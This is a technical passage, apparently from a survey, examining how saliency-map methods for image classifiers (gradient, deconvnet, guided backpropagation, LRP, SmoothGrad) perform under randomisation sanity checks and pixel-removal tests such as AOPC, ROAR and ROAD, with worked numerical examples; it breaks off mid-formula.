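Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to the deconvnet and several versions of LRP, and looked for the cause of the failures. Their main theorem covers the positive-only version of LRP ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), in which each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of these matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix as the number of layers grows, and a rank-1 matrix turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same map.

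For a simple illustration, suppose every layer uses the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two classes start with the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common.

| Layers passed | Signal for the first class | Signal for the second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
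| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Two signals have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point in the same direction. After three layers, the classes are almost indistinguishable. Negative matrix entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps the two signals at right angles however many times it is applied.

The example network is too shallow for much convergence, but this version of LRP already leaves out most of what distinguishes the classes. Its maps are (3, 0, 0) for class 1 and (−1, 0, 0) for class 2, which differ only in size and sign. Sixt and colleagues saw the sign of whole maps flip in the same way when they randomised the last layer of a large network.

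To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random signals backward through two photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, for 200 photographs. For nearly all the altered backward passes, the two signals ended with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic LRP formula, which equals gradient times input in such networks, and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's rule lets positive and negative signals influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

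The theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because their weight matrices contain negative entries and rectification makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a different kind of failure and cite Nie and colleagues' theory for it. In practice, though, the result was similar. The SSIM between maps of the correct class and of a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods. It was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others, including the gradient, which is consistent with maps that keep their outline while their details change.

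The clearest example from Sixt and colleagues is a photograph of a cat and a dog. The positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical, although the evidence for the two classes is in different parts of the picture. Sixt and colleagues think such failures went unnoticed partly because the standard datasets label only one object per photograph. It is also easy to blame the network for a strange map when nobody knows what the correct map would be.

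### Objections to the randomisation tests

The result of a randomisation test can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. A good method should highlight a different object for each network, and its maps should not look like those of a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. They concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer either method.

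This result can be reconciled with the earlier ones, because the two networks had been trained separately and so presumably had different convolutional filters. If guided maps depend on those filters, they can show that one network had learned to respond to shapes and the other to digits. Telling apart two classes of the same network is harder, because the classes share all their filters and differ only in the last layer. Yona and Greenfeld's result is therefore good evidence that guided backpropagation is more than an edge detector, but not that it can explain one class's score as opposed to another's.

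Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They were puzzled that guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient on this test but better when they blurred the pixels each method ranked highest.

Their first objection is that noise gets the best marks. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM includes the factor

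$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated random pictures have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test registers a large change. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would pass easily. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a low similarity could come from the randomised weights or just from the speckle.

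The second objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the water blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is 10 times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more after randomisation, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, the class scores may hardly change. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new scores were still strongly correlated with the old ones.

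They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they reject using the amount of change to rank two methods that have both passed the test. This seems right, and it removes much of the credit the gradient earned in 2018. But their second objection justifies only some similarity between maps, not near-identity. In the example network, both classes depend on the second pixel, so a faithful map should highlight it for both. It should also show that brightening the pixel lowers one score and raises the other. The guided map doesn't show this, even when no weights have been randomised.

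Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test. One version averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the comparison between pictures and asks how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tests explanation methods on satellite and aerial images, writes this second version as

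$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

where $\Phi$ is the map for the image $x$, $f$ is the trained network, $f_R$ is the random one and $\xi$ measures complexity. A map whose complexity rises from 5 to 6 scores 0.2. This avoids the problem with the SSIM, since a method that always prints noise would score about 0. On the other hand, a map could move to an entirely different object without becoming more complex, and the score wouldn't register it.

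### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both kinds of test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* uses SSIM to compare maps for a correct class and another class, as Sixt and colleagues did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' layer-by-layer randomisation to a new type of vision transformer, and the transformer's maps changed considerably. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a test of fidelity to the model.

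Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) respond most directly to the theories of 2018 to 2022 in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP work in essentially the same way. Both discard negative terms from the backward signal, and adding up what remains of the active units' weights gives something close to the input. Their version of the recovery theorem requires only that the weights be equally likely to point in any direction, not that they be normally distributed.

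They tested this against each of the earlier explanations on VGG-16:

- **Nie and colleagues:** Random weights drawn from a ring, which aren't normal but have no preferred direction, recovered the image about as well as normal weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, did much worse. This supports the broader theorem.
- **Sixt and colleagues:** Setting most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, instead of randomising them, removed much of the content of the maps. The maps are therefore not immune to every change in those layers.
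- **Binder and colleagues:** In the higher layers, starting from the weakest 10% of active units gave nearly the same map as starting from the strongest 10%. Strong activations can't be the main reason that the maps persist.

The second result supports the maps only to a limited extent. Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers, and a method that responds to that much damage may still miss the difference between two classes.

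They suggest reading these maps as the information that reaches the network's decision, not as scores for the pixels. To test this, they rescaled guided maps to look like ordinary images and fed them back into a classifier of small photographs. For some images, the network's response stayed close to its response to the original image, and for others it changed a lot. The network had labelled the first group correctly more often. Guided maps might therefore help check whether the features they show are enough for a correct decision, though they don't reliably show which pixels favour which class.

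*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* cites the 2018 checks as one reason to search for important regions by masking them instead of using backward passes. It applies the concern they raised to gradient maps, deconvnets and guided backpropagation, although the plain gradient had passed the checks.

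## Whether the highlighted pixels matter when they are removed

If a heatmap highlights the pixels that a classifier relies on, removing those pixels should make the class score fall quickly. Researchers use this test to compare heatmaps without judging them by eye. Bach and colleagues applied an early version to black-and-white images in 2015, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs the same year. The results for gradient and deconvnet maps depend a good deal on the removal method.

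### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their relevance in the heatmap.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with uninformative values and run the classifier on the result.
3. Replace the next region as well, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue until $L$ regions are gone.
4. Average the drops in the classifier's output over all the steps, and then over many images.

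The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big) \right\rangle$$

where $f$ is the output for the class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. The curve in the name plots the output against the number of replaced regions. The faster it falls, the more area lies above it, so a higher AOPC is better.

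The example network has six possible removal orders. With 0 as the replacement, they give these results for the image (3, 1, 2):

| Order of removal | Score of class 1 at each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 3, 0, −2, 0 | 2.75 |
| First, third, second | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Second, first, third | 3, 4, −2, 0 | 1.75 |
| Third, first, second | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second, third, first | 3, 4, 6, 0 | −0.25 |
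| Third, second, first | 3, 4, 6, 0 | −0.25 |

A random order scores 1.17 on average. Gradient times input, (6, −1, −2), gives the best order. The gradient map, (2, 1, 1), ranks the first pixel first but ties the other two, and it averages 2.375 over the two ways of breaking the tie. Ranking the pixels by the absolute values of the deconvnet map, (1, 1, 0), gives an average of 2.25. Even the map of single-pixel score drops, (3, −1, −1), scores only 2.375, because it doesn't measure the effect of removing several pixels together.

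The test counts a pixel as relevant if altering it lowers the output, which is the first of the four views of relevance. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, object that applying this standard to every heatmap is unfair to methods with a different purpose. For a linear classifier with the score $2x_1 + x_2$ and the image (1, 5), setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the score by 2, and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 5. A decomposition of the score into these contributions correctly ranks the second pixel first. The gradient ranks the first pixel first because its weight is larger, which is correct for small changes of equal size but gives a worse AOPC.

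Removal tests favor methods that find regions by altering the image. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* includes such a test on photographs that a 101-layer network had classified correctly. The network's average output during removal, where lower is better, was 0.375 for gradient maps, 0.248 for RISE and 0.130 for a greedy search that repeatedly adds the region that helps most. The search took about 4,000 runs of the network, while a gradient takes one backward pass. The search also chose its regions by measuring the network's output on partly covered images, which is very close to what the test measures, so its lower score isn't evidence that the gradient is a poor measure of sensitivity.

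### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues compared heatmaps from gradients, deconvnets and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which contains photographs of objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes. They used two existing networks unchanged, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on MIT Places. They used the second network for both scene datasets. They computed each heatmap for the class that the network predicted.

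Each step replaced a region of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. A region covered 0.157% of the image, so 100 steps replaced 15.7% of it. The process was repeated ten times to reduce the effect of the random values. Running two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. The deconvnet came second and was clearly better than a random order, and the gradient came last. On MIT Places the gradient beat the random order, at least in the early steps, but on SUN397 it did worse.

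Samek and colleagues say the gradient did poorly because it describes the effect of very small changes in a particular direction, while the test is about finding regions where almost any replacement would destroy the prediction. They add that its values might be unreliable on SUN397 because the network had never trained on those pictures. The gradient's better result on MIT Places, with the same network, is consistent with this, but the two datasets could differ in other ways too.

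They attribute LRP's lead over the deconvnet to how LRP treats negative evidence and normalises between layers, which they say makes its heatmaps less noisy. The file sizes are consistent with this, since noisy images compress badly. On SUN397, the average heatmap file was 183 kilobytes for the gradient, 166 for the deconvnet and 154 for LRP. However, a small file shows only that a heatmap is simple, and even a blank heatmap, which explains nothing, would have a small file.

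All five people who ran the comparison had helped to develop LRP. Their precautions included using other people's networks and keeping LRP's earlier settings instead of tuning them. The test doesn't depend on the conservation rule, and they argue that it therefore doesn't favour LRP. But the linear example shows that a decomposition can match the effect of removal where a derivative doesn't.

LRP may also have done better because it kept the signs of its values. For the gradient and the deconvnet, Samek and colleagues combined the three colour values with a norm, which discards the sign. A region that counted strongly against the class could therefore rank near the top of a gradient or deconvnet map, and replacing it might raise the class score. They didn't test signed versions of these two methods, so it isn't clear how much of LRP's lead came from keeping the signs.

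The AOPC also depends on the network. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the AOPC and the network's accuracy rose together during training. Comparing two heatmap methods therefore only makes sense on the same network.

### A falling score may just mean a strange image

The usual objection to altering pixels is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. It is especially strong for this test, which alters so many pixels at once. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%,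 which shows that the first network failed even though most of the information needed to name the object was still in the photographs.

Wang and Wang found a case where the ranking of the methods changed because removing pixels made the images look unnatural. They removed single pixels from ImageNet photographs and recorded the class score. At first, removing pixels at random lowered the score faster than removing the ones that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random removal covers the whole picture with speckle, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a compact patch.

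To separate the effect of the pixels' location from the effect of their scattering, Wang and Wang took the top 15,000 to 30,000 pixels from Grad-CAM and removed them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either a fully random order or Grad-CAM's own order, so both location and scattering seem to matter. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't change one without affecting the other somewhat.

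In the same experiment, the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all beat the other methods, including Grad-CAM. Their top pixels are also scattered, and random removal benefited from scattering without using any information about the network, so this result is weak evidence in their favour.

### Training a new network after the removal

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with a method they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test photograph, train a new network on the altered photographs, and measure its accuracy. If the heatmap found the informative pixels, even the new network should do badly.

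They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 contained information about the label. They used what they regard as the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the test made a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

All 16 features in this example contained a shared random disturbance. A linear classifier can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other 4, so the original classifier probably relied on those 12. If so, the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected that classifier's use of them, whereas the test with retraining correctly showed which features contain information that some classifier could use.

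For the main experiment, Hooker and colleagues used the ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 datasets. They replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour and trained five networks for each condition. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than ranking the pixels at random, on every dataset and at every percentage. They were no better than a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that uses no information about the network. At 90% removal on ImageNet, the best and worst of the three methods differed by only 3.62 percentage points.

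These poor results depend partly on the sign of the values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking them, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring can only change the order of the pixels if some values are negative, so the unsquared rankings must have placed strongly negative pixels at the bottom. Simonyan and colleagues' gradient map uses absolute values, which give the same order as squares for any single derivative. The fairest summary for that map is therefore that it does slightly better than random, rather than worse. Averaging squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each photograph did far better than random.

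Redundancy is another reason for caution, because if two parts of a photograph provide the same information, a retrained network can learn to use whichever part remains. In a retraining test on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall for guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. The original network might still have relied on many of those pixels.

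### Filling the gaps less visibly

Retraining creates its own problem, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) show in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can learn the answer from the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a poor score.

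They tested whether this happens with real heatmaps by training a network on CIFAR-10 using only the shapes of the removed areas, without any pixel values. For some heatmaps, the network classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

To hide the shapes, they fill each gap with a blend of its surroundings. A missing pixel gets the value

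$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

plus a little noise. If the direct neighbours are all 120 and the diagonal ones all 90, the new value is 80 + 30 = 110 before the noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. Rong and colleagues call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

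The measure of improvement was whether different versions of the test ranked eight heatmap methods in the same order. One version removes the most relevant pixels first and another the least relevant. The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

| Versions compared | Filling with one colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
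| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The agreement between tests is a large improvement, though both tests could still be wrong. The eight methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three variants of each. Plain guided backpropagation did badly in both removal orders. Rong and colleagues didn't include the plain gradient or the deconvnet.

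### Blurring a heatmap improves its marks

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that both ROAR and ROAD give better results to smooth heatmaps. Blurring the heatmaps from a range of methods before running the tests improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

A blur filter has no access to the network, so it can't add any information about it. Song and colleagues state this formally. Let $A$ be the heatmap, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred version, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the network together with the explanation method. The information that a heatmap contains about $Z$ can then only stay the same or shrink:

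$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X)\;\le\; I(Z;A\mid X)$$

In one extreme example, each image has two pixels, and the label is the value of the first one. A heatmap marks whichever pixel the network treats as important. If someone alters every heatmap to mark the first pixel, whatever the network does, the heatmaps no longer contain any information about the network. They still get a perfect score, because removing the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

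Still, a better score after blurring doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Speckle can hide which part of a picture a heatmap favours, and averaging neighbouring values may reveal it. Song and colleagues' experiment, which used no heatmaps, is stronger evidence of a problem with the score. They removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71.0% with scattered pixels removed and 28.2% with a rectangle removed. Neither choice used information about the network, so a heatmap with compact bright areas starts with a large advantage over one with scattered bright pixels. Wang and Wang's test had the opposite bias, favouring scattered pixels, because they didn't retrain the network.

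A fairer test would therefore compare each heatmap with a random one of similar smoothness. Gradient maps may do poorly under ROAR partly because they are speckled. In Song and colleagues' experiments, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy between methods.

### How much the replacement matters

The test's results depend on what replaces the removed pixels, as do heatmaps made by altering pixels. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of an image. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling every segment with the same colour, whichever colour was used. The average colour hid less as segments got smaller, because small segments are often nearly uniform in colour.

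Filling the gaps more naturally doesn't remove every problem either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple program to fill them to match their surroundings. Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest made the output fall fastest at first, but it then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that LRP and occlusion avoid them.

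Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied the replacement problem in breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans and tested heatmaps on 116. The network classified 57% of the test scans correctly, which is moderate for three classes.

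They removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the network's confidence over the whole removal, so lower numbers are better. They tried four kinds of removal. Three filled the patches with an extreme black value, an extreme white value or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, put nothing in the patch's place and instead made the transformer ignore it. These are the results for a random order and four of the methods:

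| Method | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the kind of removal. This seems overstated for the top two methods. They swap places, but in every column their confidence intervals overlap and both stay ahead of the rest.

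The column for black patches supports the conclusion much better. It shows almost no difference between any method and a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black value lay outside the range of the real scans, so black patches probably disturbed the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the best methods were far ahead of random, so anyone who had tried only black patches would have wrongly concluded that none of these heatmaps worked.

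The study covered seven methods but not the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, so it is evidence about the test and only indirect evidence about those three methods.

### Why the deconvnet beat the gradient

The deconvnet's second place in 2015 is surprising, because its maps hardly depend on the class. Samek and colleagues suggest that the deconvnet captures more of an object's overall structure than the gradient does, but they didn't isolate the cause. Later experiments tested some possible explanations, though in other settings.

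The test may barely penalise a map that is the same for every class. Samek and colleagues explained only the predicted class, so such a map lost nothing as long as it covered evidence for that class. The MRI study partly checks this, because Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over all three classes. With attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's result from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random result of 0.512, but barely changed Grad-SAM's, from 0.412 to 0.403. The effect of ignoring the class therefore depends on the method, although the averaged maps also treated negative gradients differently, which may account for some of the change.

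The deconvnet may also do better than the gradient when pixels are removed because it highlights edges. On the two scene datasets, Samek and colleagues describe the gradient maps as close to random, while the deconvnet maps picked out some of the structure in the scene. Replacing a region full of edges probably destroys more evidence than replacing a patch of sky. Hooker and colleagues found that a Sobel filter, which only detects edges, did at least as well as gradient maps, although they didn't test the deconvnet. The deconvnet's advantage is less likely to come from finding the main object, since the gradient located objects better in Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation experiment.

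The size of the regions may matter too. A region of 9 by 9 pixels has 81 values, and in a speckled map a few extreme ones may not represent the whole region. The deconvnet maps were less noisy, judging by their file sizes. Song and colleagues' results support the general idea that smoother maps do better when compact areas are removed, and the gradient did well when Wang and Wang removed single pixels. But Samek and colleagues used only one region size, so the effect of size on their comparison remains untested.

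The last candidate is the difference between a tiny change and a complete replacement. For a linear classifier, the effect follows from the algebra. In a deep network, one could test it by moving each region only a small part of the way towards its replacement, which Samek and colleagues didn't do. Even then, the gradient map wouldn't give the ideal order. If a pixel with the value $x_i$ moves a small fraction $t$ of the way towards random values with the average $\mu$, the expected score drop is approximately

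$$t\,(x_i-\mu)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel with the average value has an expected drop of zero, however large its derivative. In the example image with an average of 2, the expected drops for the three pixels are proportional to 2, 1 and 0, while the gradient map gives the second and third pixels the same value. The size of the change therefore explains only part of the mismatch between the gradient map and the test.

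### Planting a cue with a known answer

All these versions of the test infer which pixels matter from what happens after a removal. With a planted cue, the researcher knows the answer in advance, having put the deciding feature there. Birchfield's white squares on automobile pictures are such a cue. The network's accuracy fell sharply without them, which confirmed that it relied on them, so a faithful heatmap of a marked automobile should highlight the corner with the square. Researchers need this confirmation because a network may ignore a planted cue and learn something else.

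Yona and Greenfeld's pictures, which combined a shape with a digit, also had a known answer, and gradient maps and guided backpropagation both passed that test. But telling two whole objects apart is fairly easy, and it doesn't show whether the maps rank the pixels within an object correctly.

Wang and Wang changed the weights of the top-left pixel in a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that it contributed more than any other pixel to every class score. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%. They then ran the Pointing Game, a test that checks whether the highest value in a heatmap falls inside a box around the object. Heatmaps of the pixels' true contributions passed for 100% of the pictures before the change and for none afterwards. A correct heatmap can therefore fail a test based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the object.

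However, the corner pixel raised every class score by the same amount, so it had no effect on the labels or the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret's trick of adding the same function to every score works this way. Highlighting the corner therefore correctly explains the class score but not the decision. Birchfield's square doesn't have this ambiguity, because it changed which label the network gave.

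A planted cue could distinguish between the methods. Suppose a network's score for "automobile" depends only on the brightness $x$ of the white square, through the saturating function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Removing the square means setting $x$ to 0.

| Brightness of the square | Score drop when it is removed | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
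| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient highlights the dim square but not the bright one, because the score has levelled off. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet highlight neither. Their rectification blocks the backward signal at the ReLU because it is negative (−1), even though brightening the dim square would raise the score.

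## Whether noise in gradient maps comes from the method or the network

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical one for a gazelle, where the bright pixels only roughly match the parts a person would pick out. A few pixels also have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map can look almost black unless one caps the highest 1% of values.

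The gradient may be a poor measure of relevance, in which case a better method would remove the speckle. Or the gradient may be right, and the network's score really does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues wanted cleaner maps, but they conceded that one can't tell in advance which explanation is correct.

### Different slopes for look-alike images

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In the example network, this happens between the images (3, 1.99, 2) and (3, 2.01, 2). The class score has a kink at each switching point, and in a photograph classifier even a small change to the image can cross many of these kinks.

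Smilkov and colleagues slowly added a little random noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The picture looked the same throughout and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivatives varied widely. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes two nearly indistinguishable photographs that a network labelled "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. Their gradient maps were remarkably different. The second photograph came from a search for the largest possible change in the map, so the pair doesn't show how much maps typically change.

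Gradients get noisier as networks get deeper. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

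Their explanation is a counting argument. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any given input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. The correlation between the two gradients after $L$ layers is then

$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers. Skip connections slow this decline. With batch normalisation, which keeps the units' values at a standard scale, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer network of this kind, the theory gives a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

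These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about shared units also fits two unrelated photographs better than two similar ones, which would share most of their active units. If 98% of the active units in each layer stayed on, the same calculation would give a correlation of $0.98^{50}$, or 0.36, after 50 layers. Depth can therefore turn a small difference between images into a large difference between gradients, but the theory can't be used to predict the size of that difference in a trained classifier.

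Kinks explain why the map changes between similar images, but neighbouring pixels can differ within one map even without kinks. For example, a linear classifier with the score $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ has no kinks, and its gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) for every image. This map alternates from pixel to pixel, but it exactly describes a classifier that compares neighbouring pixels.

### Averaging over noisy copies

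SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. If $M_c(x)$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$, the new map is

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

where each $\delta_i$ adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. They saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 copies. The best noise level was usually 10% to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, or about 26 to 51 brightness levels for an image that uses the full range from 0 to 255. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5% to 20%.

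Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random photographs and found that SmoothGrad's maps consistently looked more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially when the object had a uniform background.

What the average measures follows from a short piece of algebra. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average score,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\delta)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\delta)\big]$$

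so, as Sarpong and Commey point out, SmoothGrad with signed values gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. This doesn't hold if one averages absolute values. A derivative that is 1 for half of the copies and −1 for the other half has a signed average of 0 but an absolute average of 1.

In the example network, the image (3, 2, 2) puts unit B exactly at its kink. With a little noise, B is on in half of the copies, which have the gradient (2, −1, −1), and off in the other half, which have the gradient (2, −2, 0). The average, (2, −1.5, −0.5), correctly describes the average effect of a small change over all the noisy copies. But it isn't one of the network's four possible gradients, so SmoothGrad's map describes a slightly different function from the network's.

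*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites an analysis that concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the identity above, at least when the gradients keep their signs and SmoothGrad averages over enough noisy copies of the image.

A cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. Averaging removes whatever varies between the copies, even if the network relied on it for the original image. The copies are also visibly grainy, and a network trained on clean photographs may process them differently. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, and they acknowledge that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. A better result in a pixel-removal test wouldn't show that a map is more accurate either,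 since Song and colleagues found that blurring a heatmap usually improves its result.

SmoothGrad would leave the linear classifier's alternating map unchanged, because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy of the image. But it removes much of the speckle from maps of photographs, so much of that speckle must depend on the exact pixel values. This is a good reason not to treat the gradient at one point as a summary of how the network handles similar images.

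### Smoothing the network itself

If the speckle comes from the network, changing the network should change the speckle even when the explanation method stays the same. Smilkov and colleagues saw an early sign of this when training networks on noisy images made the plain gradient maps cleaner. Adding SmoothGrad made them cleaner still.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the role of the kinks more directly. They replaced each ReLU with a version whose kink they had rounded off by averaging it with a bell curve, and trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of rounding. They measured the graininess of a map by its expected frequency,

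$$\text{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

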